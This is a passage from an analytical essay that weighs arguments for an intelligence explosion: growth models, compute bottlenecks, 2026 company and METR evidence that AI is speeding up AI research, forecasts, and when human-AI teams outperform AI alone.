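which means that *p* = 2 − *h*. Progress speeds up if *h* is less than 1, because the researchers then improve faster than the problems get harder.

Chips doubled in capacity about every two years, so they improved by a factor of about three million from 1971 to 2014. If they became eighteen times harder to improve in that time, *h* is only about 0.19 and *p* is about 1.8. So if chip research had grown in proportion to chip power, Moore's law would have accelerated dramatically. Thorstad's best example is therefore evidence against an intelligence explosion only if people do the research.

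That calculation overstates the case for Good's argument, because doubling the transistors on a chip isn't equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. Estimates for other fields are also much less favorable to it. For the productivity of the whole American economy, Bloom and his colleagues estimate that *h* is about 3, which would make progress slow to a crawl even if the researchers improved along with everything else. So we need to know how quickly ideas get harder to find in AI research, not just that they do.

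In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that evolution made brains three or four times larger between our ape-like ancestors and us without any sign that each gain in intelligence was harder to get than the last. But much of what separates us from apes comes from language and from learning what earlier generations found out, which may have been a single large gain that can't be repeated.

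The feedback in the equation also answers two of Walsh's objections. He sees no reason why human intelligence should be a special point, since it is only one point on a scale that runs from the cockroach through the mouse to us. He's right that nature doesn't single it out, but it matters here because people currently do AI research, and a machine that can replace them can do the research that improves AI. Walsh also argues that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it, and observes that networks that had learned to recognize speech didn't improve the learning algorithm. But improving learning algorithms is itself a task that human researchers do, so human-level AI could do it by definition, even though a speech recognizer can't.

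### What is a fitted curve worth?

The best warning about equations like this one comes from the study of human population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday* (1960), fitted one to estimates of how many people had been alive at different times. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they used 24 estimates covering the years from 0 to 1958. Their formula for the population in year *t* was

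*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

This is the growth equation with *p* very close to 2. The population becomes infinite when *t* reaches 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. *Time* magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't really believe this would happen, and he was partly joking about the exact day.

The formula was based on the sensible idea that more people make more inventions, which let the world support more people. It was also fairly accurate for decades after its publication. It gives 4.7 billion people for 1987, when there were about 5 billion. Umpleby's website lists a *Science* article from that year titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

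By then the formula was already wrong about the growth rate. It required population growth to speed up from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 2.5 percent in 1987, but actual growth had peaked at slightly over 2 percent in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8 percent. The total population was still above the formula's curve only because it had built up a lead. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, which compares the formula with newer data, the population dropped below the curve around 2000. At the start of 2026 the formula gave 205 billion people, about 25 times the actual number.

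The fit described nearly two thousand years of history quite well but was useless for predicting how that trend would end. As people became richer they had fewer children, so extra resources no longer produced more people, even though the world hadn't run out of food. In Chalmers's terms, this was a motivational defeater. Machines won't have the same reasons to stop, but one step in their feedback loop could also fail while all the usual measures still looked normal.

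The physicist Theodore Modis makes a similar criticism of Kurzweil's curves. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that growth in nature follows an S-curve, which is nearly exponential at first, then slows down and levels off at a ceiling *L*:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*(1 − *I*/*L*)

When *I* is 1 percent of the ceiling, growth is still 99 percent as fast as it would be without one. Kurzweil could therefore be mistaking the bottom of an S-curve for an exponential that will continue. Modis also distrusts Kurzweil's charts, in which great historical events seem to come closer and closer together. Kurzweil drew partly on a list that Modis had compiled, and Modis thought an S-curve fit it better. Recent events also look more important to us than they will in a thousand years, which would make almost any such list seem to accelerate.

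Modis is right that an exponential curve doesn't show that growth will continue. But even if progress follows an S-curve, we can't infer from that where it will level off. If it does so at a thousand times human ability, Hawking's forecast could still come true. Kurzweil also replies that when one technology levels off, another takes over, as transistors did when they replaced vacuum tubes.

History gives some support to the idea that growth can speed up abruptly. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years between then and the Industrial Revolution, and every fifteen years since. If machines caused another jump of that size, the economy might double every month or even every week. These estimates make an explosion somewhat less extraordinary than Thorstad suggests. But two jumps are very little evidence,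 and the oldest figures are rough guesses.

### Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

One popular argument for the singularity is about speed alone. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work that their designers put in, and that machines as capable as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

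2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and human-level AIs take over that research, running on the faster computers as they arrive. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year, and each later one half as long as the one before, so the machines would get through infinitely many doublings in four years. Hutter considers this the most compelling argument for a singularity, but he doesn't think it shows that anything would become more intelligent. Walsh similarly objects that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess.

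Hutter imagines a world of simulated people inside a computer. If the computer speeds up the people and everything around them equally, they won't notice, though events outside will seem to slow down. If it speeds up only the people, they will have longer to think about each thing they see, so they should make better decisions. But there is probably a limit to how much anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information.

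Running a dog's mind faster wouldn't give it human insight, but this limit matters less for Good's argument because human-level AI would start with human abilities. If a program can already do what a good researcher does, running it a hundred times faster gives us about a century of thought in a year. Speed won't give it ideas that no person could have, but it could still leave human researchers far behind. Whether it does depends on how often it has to wait for slower processes.

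Hutter also asks whether intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, thinking faster can't improve on perfect play. There is also a perfect way to play chess, though no computer could search every line of play to the end. Hutter and Shane Legg defined intelligence more generally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They measured it on a scale from 0 to 1, so intelligence on this scale can't grow without limit. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest score, but no computer can run it.

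A limit would prevent an explosion only if it were close to human ability, and Hutter doubts that it is. Walsh also raises physical limits, such as the speed of light, as an objection, but he too sees no reason to think that people are near them. Signals in the brain travel at about 100 metres a second at most, so machines could send signals much faster without reaching the speed of light.

Walsh's remaining objection is that even exponential improvements won't overcome the undecidable and intractable problems described earlier. This is true, but it applies to people as well. A machine could be much better than we are at physics or engineering and still be unable to solve those problems. Walsh acknowledges that researchers often find good approximate answers to problems that nobody can solve exactly, though he expects that some problems can't be approximated well either.

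### Waiting for experiments and hardware

Thorstad also argues that whatever is hardest to speed up could limit progress. According to a summary of his paper, no algorithm can run faster than its slowest part. If a research project spends a fifth of its time waiting for experiments, and nothing can shorten the wait, then even infinitely fast thinking would make the project at most five times as fast.

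Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to work out how much intelligence helps when every idea needs a test. In his model, an intelligent researcher is one who is likely to pick the best test to run next. Otherwise the researcher picks at random. Suppose one test in ten is worth running. A researcher who picks the best test 90 percent of the time runs a useful one with probability

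0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

For a researcher who picks the best test only 10 percent of the time, the probability is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

The better researcher makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. If useful tests were much rarer, this advantage would approach 9, the ratio of 90 to 10, but never exceed it. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always picked the best test took 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 units when each test took one.

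Luuk has a point, since even a brilliant biologist has to wait for cells to grow. But the limit of 9 comes partly from how he defines intelligence. His model holds the time per test fixed, while good scientists also invent quicker tests, run many at once and learn more from each result. Luuk accepts that the limits are weaker in purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, though tests that involve training a large model take weeks or months on expensive chips.

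Hardware is slower to change, because a new chip factory takes years to build and data centres need enormous amounts of electricity. Chalmers concedes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of a resource such as energy, though he expects resources to last for many generations of machines. Better machines could eventually help to build factories and power stations more quickly, but an intelligence explosion that had to wait for this would take years rather than the days or weeks some writers imagine.

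### Could better software be enough?

Researchers have therefore concentrated on a version of Good's argument that needs no new hardware. In this version, AI systems do all the AI research on a fixed stock of chips. When they find a more efficient algorithm, the same chips can run more AI systems, or smarter ones, which then find the next algorithm sooner. Hutter wrote in 2012 that an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware seemed implausible. Several groups have since tried to estimate whether it could happen.

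The main quantity in these models is *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. In the simple equation above, *r* is 1/*h*, so progress speeds up if *r* is greater than 1. For illustration, suppose that the first doubling takes six months and that a shortage of chips never slows the research:

| *r* | *p* | Each doubling takes | Time to a thousandfold gain |
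|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.80 | 15% longer than the last | 10.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | as long as the last | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 11% less time than the last | 3.1 years |
| 1.4 | 1.29 | 18% less time than the last | 2.4 years |

The values in the table reflect published estimates. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated *r* from the history of several kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, both very uncertain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organization Forethought use a middle estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and assume that *r* falls as software approaches its physical limits. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress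 into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

These probabilities depend heavily on ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose by judgement, as they acknowledge. The historical estimates of *r* may also be too high for a world in which the chips stay the same. While researchers were improving their software, they were also getting far more computing power to test their ideas, and some of the progress may have come from the extra computing. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many of the biggest gains in the efficiency of AI training appear only in very large models. That makes it harder to keep finding such gains without more hardware.

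So the dispute is largely about whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high if one input easily replaces another and zero if the two are useful only in a fixed ratio, like left and right shoes. Let *C* be the computing power available for experiments and *L* the amount of thinking, each starting at 1 and equally important. A standard formula for the amount of research is

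*R* = (½*C*ˢ + ½*L*ˢ)^(1/*s*)

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − *s*). If *C* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, the results are very different for different elasticities:

| Elasticity | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Using figures they collected from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the companies changed the balance between staff and computing as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. Their first estimate was about 2.6, which would mean that a shortage of chips couldn't stop an explosion.

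They then allowed for experiments having to grow along with the best models. If an idea needs testing on a model close to the largest size, the relevant measure is how many such tests a company can run, not its total computing power. With this change the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that a shortage of chips would stop an explosion almost at once.

Four companies over a decade provide too little data to choose between these answers. The truth is probably in between, since researchers learn a good deal from small models but have to confirm some results on large ones. Davidson thinks the limit is fairly high, because machines with more time to think could design experiments that need less computing power and waste fewer of them. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is a guess.

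Slower progress wouldn't prevent AI from overtaking people, however. In the row where *r* is 0.83, there is no explosion, but software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in about ten years. Walsh himself expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years of 2016, but he denied that it would arrive through runaway growth and thought that we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". Hawking's claim that AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate is therefore harder to defend than his claim that it would surpass us.

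Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch argued in late 2025 that experiments, rather than better models, are needed to settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen. For example, an AI company could give similar research teams very different amounts of computing power and measure how much less the teams with less computing power discovered.

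## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Premise 3 became partly measurable in 2026, when the companies that make the most capable AI systems began to publish figures on how much of their own research those systems do. The *Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, uses "AI R&D automation" to mean the growing delegation of research work to AI. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the full automation of that work, so that AI builds the next generation of AI without human help. Hawking's forecast depends on something much closer to RSI than the partial automation the companies' figures describe.

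### What the companies count

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This share is a weak measure of Claude's contribution to research, because a person may have decided what the code should do and most code is routine.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. If the ratings overstate Claude's role, the true share is below 26 percent, though a steady bias wouldn't explain so large a rise.

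OpenAI set itself a different goal, an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached the goal. By mid-August, its research staff were running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human working time. However, the figure includes time agents spent on failed runs.

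OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still decided what to work on and which results to pursue.

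OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, with data up to October, shows that the agents' success rates had risen since March from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Working autonomously, the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent that involved launching one, and 25 percent that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

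Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested the less well-defined part of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Still, the agents failed at judging what makes a good result rather than at writing the code, which is consistent with OpenAI's figures.

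Google's leaders have made similar claims, though these are remarks rather than measurements. The Random Archivist's *2027* quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill".

### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

Waiting for experiments limits how fast research can go, as described earlier, and so does any other work that AI can't speed up. If AI makes 80 percent of the work instant and the other 20 percent stays as slow as before, the whole goes five times faster at most. The same arithmetic works for any share of the work:

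| Share of the work that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI does its share 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI does its share instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

The first row uses Anthropic's figure for August. If the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads became instant and nothing else changed, research would go only about a third faster. This comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure isn't a share of working time, and Claude also helps with much of the work it doesn't lead.

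The table also shows why a small effect today doesn't mean the effect will stay small. Raising AI's share from nothing to 26 percent adds about a third to the speed, while raising it from 80 to 95 percent can multiply the speed by four. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It also says computing power may become a more important limit as the others shrink.

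However, researchers change their mix of tasks when code becomes easier to produce. They write more of it and try ideas they would once have skipped. Thomas Kwa of METR applies this to Anthropic's figures on code. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work, and every piece of useful code still needs the same amount of that work, AI could at most double their code output. A company whose output has grown by more than that must be using code differently. It may be substituting code for other work, which helps research, or writing it for less promising ideas, which helps much less.

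OpenAI reports that in a survey of its researchers, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, each person with agents does about 1.7 times as much. Asked separately, the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power, which suggests that having the agents is worth about as much as having 1.4 times the computing power. These rough estimates come from hypothetical questions, and they are far below the speedups some researchers report when asked directly how much faster they work.

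Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls on the messaging service Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast in October. METR, which had access to the polls, considered them very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and objected to its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

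### Has progress itself become faster?

A better test is to look at the models the research produces. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up AI research. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees.

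The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main finding, that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which also drew on evidence it could not publish, judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

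METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought a burst of hiring, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but didn't think they could explain why it had lasted so long. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the present acceleration to AI. Taken literally, that means AI raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, and other causes supplied the rest of the increase.

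There are several reasons to be less sure of the result than the headlines were:

- **The method matters.** Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.
- **Much depends on unreleased models.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.
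- **The tasks are easy to grade.** According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR warned that progress might not have sped up on "messy" tasks that are harder to define. It also warned that Anthropic might have understated its own earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.
- **Most of the best evidence is secret.** METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80 percent figure.

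An earlier acceleration makes the cause harder to establish. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster in 2024, apparently when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On Epoch's index, the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. AI was doing very little AI research at the time, so people can nearly double the pace with one good idea. A second such idea, kept secret at Anthropic, might look like AI speeding up its own development. The published evidence doesn't rule this out, though METR's unpublished evidence may.

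In September, before METR reported, the writer Ramez Naam made the sceptic's case in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). He argued, among other things, that OpenAI's models had shown no clear improvement on real research tasks taken from the company's work. OpenAI's later figures weaken that objection, since the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months. But those figures come from the requests that researchers happened to make, and researchers may have learned which requests agents can handle.

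### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) summarizes the two conditions in the July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

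Anthropic changed its answer within three months. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In a private version of the report, it called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

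In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling due to AI, according to the system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Then, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Its reason, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), was "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest released model, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this assessment uncertain.

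These statements are consistent because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so the difference between "not yet" and "yes" rested partly on a forecast. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors are attracted to a company that improves its product ever faster. But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and METR, which takes no payment for such work, had reached a similar conclusion five days earlier.

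Nobody involved claims that recursive self-improvement (RSI) has arrived. According to Scripps News, METR's understanding is that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November that AI could not yet build its successor but might be able to before long. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is sceptical of his motives.

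### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that for overall progress to double, the researchers themselves must become much more than twice as fast.

First, AI improves both because training uses more computing power and because better methods get more out of it. If each contributed half of the old pace, and computing power keeps growing as before, the contribution from better methods has to triple, from ½ to 1½, for the overall pace to double. If better methods had contributed two-thirds of the old pace, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

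Second, finding better methods takes thinking and experiments. Cotra assumes a simple formula in which the two matter equally and either can partly replace the other:

rate of discovery = √(thinking × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery requires nine times as much thinking. Because it's uncertain how much of the acceleration AI caused, she gives a range of four to nine times.

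Third, faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. That brings her estimate to about ten times, which she notes is surprisingly close to the staff's own estimate of 12.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because METR gave the staff's estimate almost no weight and Cotra's figure depends on the formula she chose. The less easily thinking can replace experiments, the larger the speed-up researchers would have needed, and if it replaces them very poorly, no speed-up would have been enough. In the general formula described earlier, even unlimited thinking can't multiply the rate of discovery by 2.5 if the elasticity of substitution is below about 0.57.

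METR's result therefore has some bearing on the dispute over chips. If AI doubled the pace while computing power for experiments followed its old trend, Whitfill and Wu's lower, near-zero estimate of the elasticity must be wrong. If the estimate is right, either the pace did not double or AI was not the cause. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but Infobae adds that METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and that METR has little confidence in this conclusion.

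Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The slope of Anthropic's index about doubled in October 2025. If it stays at the new level, progress will be faster but there will be no intelligence explosion. An explosion would require the slope to keep increasing because of what the machines contribute, and one change can't show whether it will. As with the growth equation, outcomes that differ enormously after ten years are hard to tell apart after one year.

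### What forecasters expect

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the last tasks will be automated as quickly as the first, which is doubtful if companies automate the easiest ones first.

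In September 2026, more than twenty researchers published a joint paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks who have warned about the dangers of AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported their view that some tentative extrapolations point to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. The paper is good evidence that serious researchers inside and outside AI companies consider an intelligence explosion a real possibility. It is weaker evidence for the 2028 date, which depends on trends continuing for longer tasks than anyone can yet measure well.

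The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also relies on such trends. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The group presented this as one plausible outcome, and several of the scenario's authors expected things to take longer. In an April 2026 update, the group estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Based on METR's findings at Anthropic, Mowshowitz thinks events are several months ahead of the scenario.

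Broader surveys give later dates, partly because they cover a more demanding milestone. In a survey from April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047.

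Because of this condition, an expert who gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does, gives it only about a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050. The survey also predates most of the companies' evidence, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the combined forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The four-year gap is partly because the second definition requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. An AI could match humans at intellectual work without that skill.

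AI Impacts, a research group, found an even larger effect of wording when it surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. Assuming that science continued without major disruption, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so at least one of these forecasts must be badly wrong, and neither deserves much weight.

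AI Impacts also asked some of the researchers directly about premise 3. It gave them the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About half of those asked thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct.

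## Must a human working with an AI outperform the AI alone?

Even if AI systems surpass people, people might keep up by working with them. This is Bishop's reason for rejecting premise 4, and his argument has three steps:

1. The human mind has faculties that no computation can reproduce (the humanity gap).
2. So however much computers improve, a human mind working alongside a future AI will always be "more powerful than that future AI system operating on its own".
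3. So the singularity will never come.

Bishop grants that computers will keep getting better at particular tasks, such as chess, driving and weather forecasting. He thinks they will always lack broader aspects of the mind, which a person can supply. The arguments for this gap have serious problems, as described earlier. Even if the gap exists, step 2 doesn't follow, because what computers lack may not affect the quality of their answers.

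Step 2 could also mean at least three different things:

- The best possible team is never worse than the AI alone.
- The human adds something, so the best possible team is better than the AI alone.
- Actual teams do better than the AI alone.

The best possible team of a human and an AI is, almost trivially, never worse than the AI alone, because it can ignore the human. But this doesn't show that the human helps, just as a coin doesn't help a calculator do arithmetic, even though the two together are no worse than the calculator alone.

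*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI that each have some of the clues to a question. In this model, combining their clues perfectly would produce better answers than the AI alone, as long as the person had at least one clue that the AI lacked.

The benefit can be large. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags her, she has a 6.5 percent chance of having the disease. If both flag her and their errors are independent, the chance is 83 percent. Two flags might therefore justify a risky treatment that one could not. But this example assumes that the doctor is as accurate as the AI, while Hawking's forecast is about machines that are much better than we are.

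### How often must the human be right to disagree?

Suppose a person and a more accurate AI answer yes-or-no questions. The person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. When they agree, the team gives that answer. When they disagree, the team has to choose, and two rates determine how well it does:

- *p* is how often the team sides with the person when she is right and the AI is wrong.
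- *q* is how often the team sides with the person when she is wrong and the AI is right.

The team's accuracy is then

*a* + *ph*(1 − *a*) − *qa*(1 − *h*)

The second term is the AI's errors that the person rescues, and the third is the AI's correct answers that she overturns. The team therefore beats the AI alone only if

*p*/*q* > *a*(1 − *h*) / [*h*(1 − *a*)]

For a person who is right 75 percent of the time, 100,000 questions would look like this:

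| AI's accuracy | AI errors she could rescue | Correct AI answers she could overturn | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18,750 | 18,750 | 1 |
| 90% | 7,500 | 22,500 | 3 |
| 99% | 750 | 24,750 | 33 |
| 99.9% | 75 | 24,975 | 333 |

If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the person must correct its errors at more than 3 times the rate at which she overturns its correct answers. If it's right 99 percent of the time, the ratio is 33. A team that settles disagreements by tossing a coin has a ratio of 1, so it does worse than the AI alone whenever the AI is more accurate than the person.

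The possible benefit shrinks too. A person who corrected every error she could and never overturned a correct answer would raise the team's accuracy from 90 to 97.5 percent in the second row, but only from 99 to 99.75 percent in the third.

Real errors are rarely independent. If people and AI systems find the same questions hard, the person can correct fewer of the AI's errors and needs an even higher ratio. Making errors on different questions from the AI would help her only slightly. Even if she were right about every question the AI got wrong, the ratios of 3 and 33 would fall only to 2.5 and 25.

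Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general result that doesn't assume independent errors. They consider teams that never reject an answer on which both members agree. Such a team achieves complementarity, which means that it beats both the human alone and the AI alone, exactly when two conditions hold:

- Human correction: when the team sides with the person against the AI, she is right more often than not.
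- Algorithmic correction: when the team sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than not.

If the AI is the more accurate of the two, human correction is enough, because algorithmic correction then follows from it.

Campagner and his colleagues checked these conditions against seven sets of clinical data. Teams of a clinician and an AI outperformed both members in three sets, all of which had unaided clinicians who were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and human correction failed. The researchers call this the "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less likely to correct it.

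The reported counts suggest a different explanation. In the knee-scan study, the radiologists kept their own answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, so they rarely adopted the AI's mistakes. But they also kept their own answer in 238 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. The other three failures look similar, though less extreme. The clinicians' main problem seems to have been that they couldn't tell who was right when they and the AI disagreed.

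### Can anyone tell when the human is right?

Trusting whoever is more confident can go wrong even if the human and the AI both judge their own confidence perfectly. Forecasters are calibrated if, for example, the things they call 60 percent likely happen 60 percent of the time. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied fixed rules that turn the probabilities from two or more calibrated forecasters into a yes-or-no answer. They proved that any rule that never does worse than the least accurate forecaster must essentially always follow one particular forecaster, except when another is completely certain.

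Their method of proof gives examples like the following set of 17 cases:

| Number of cases | Right answer | Human's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | no | 60% | 0% |
| 12 | no | 0% | 20% |

Both are calibrated. The human gives a 60 percent chance of "yes" in five cases, and the answer is "yes" in three of them. The AI gives 20 percent in fifteen cases, and the answer is "yes" in three of those. In the top row, the AI is more confident because 20 percent is further from an even chance than 60 percent, but it's wrong. Following the more confident member leads to three errors here, compared with two for the human alone and three for the AI alone.

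With another 17 cases in which the human and the AI swap roles, each makes five errors alone over all 34 cases, but a team that follows the more confident member makes six.

A team with records of earlier cases could do much better. It could learn that the answer is always "yes" when one member says 60 percent and the other says 20 percent, and would then make no errors. Teams can therefore succeed under the theorem, but they need to know how their members' judgements are related as well as how reliable each member is separately. Peng and colleagues point out that most successful methods of combining judgements either have this knowledge or use judges whose errors are independent.

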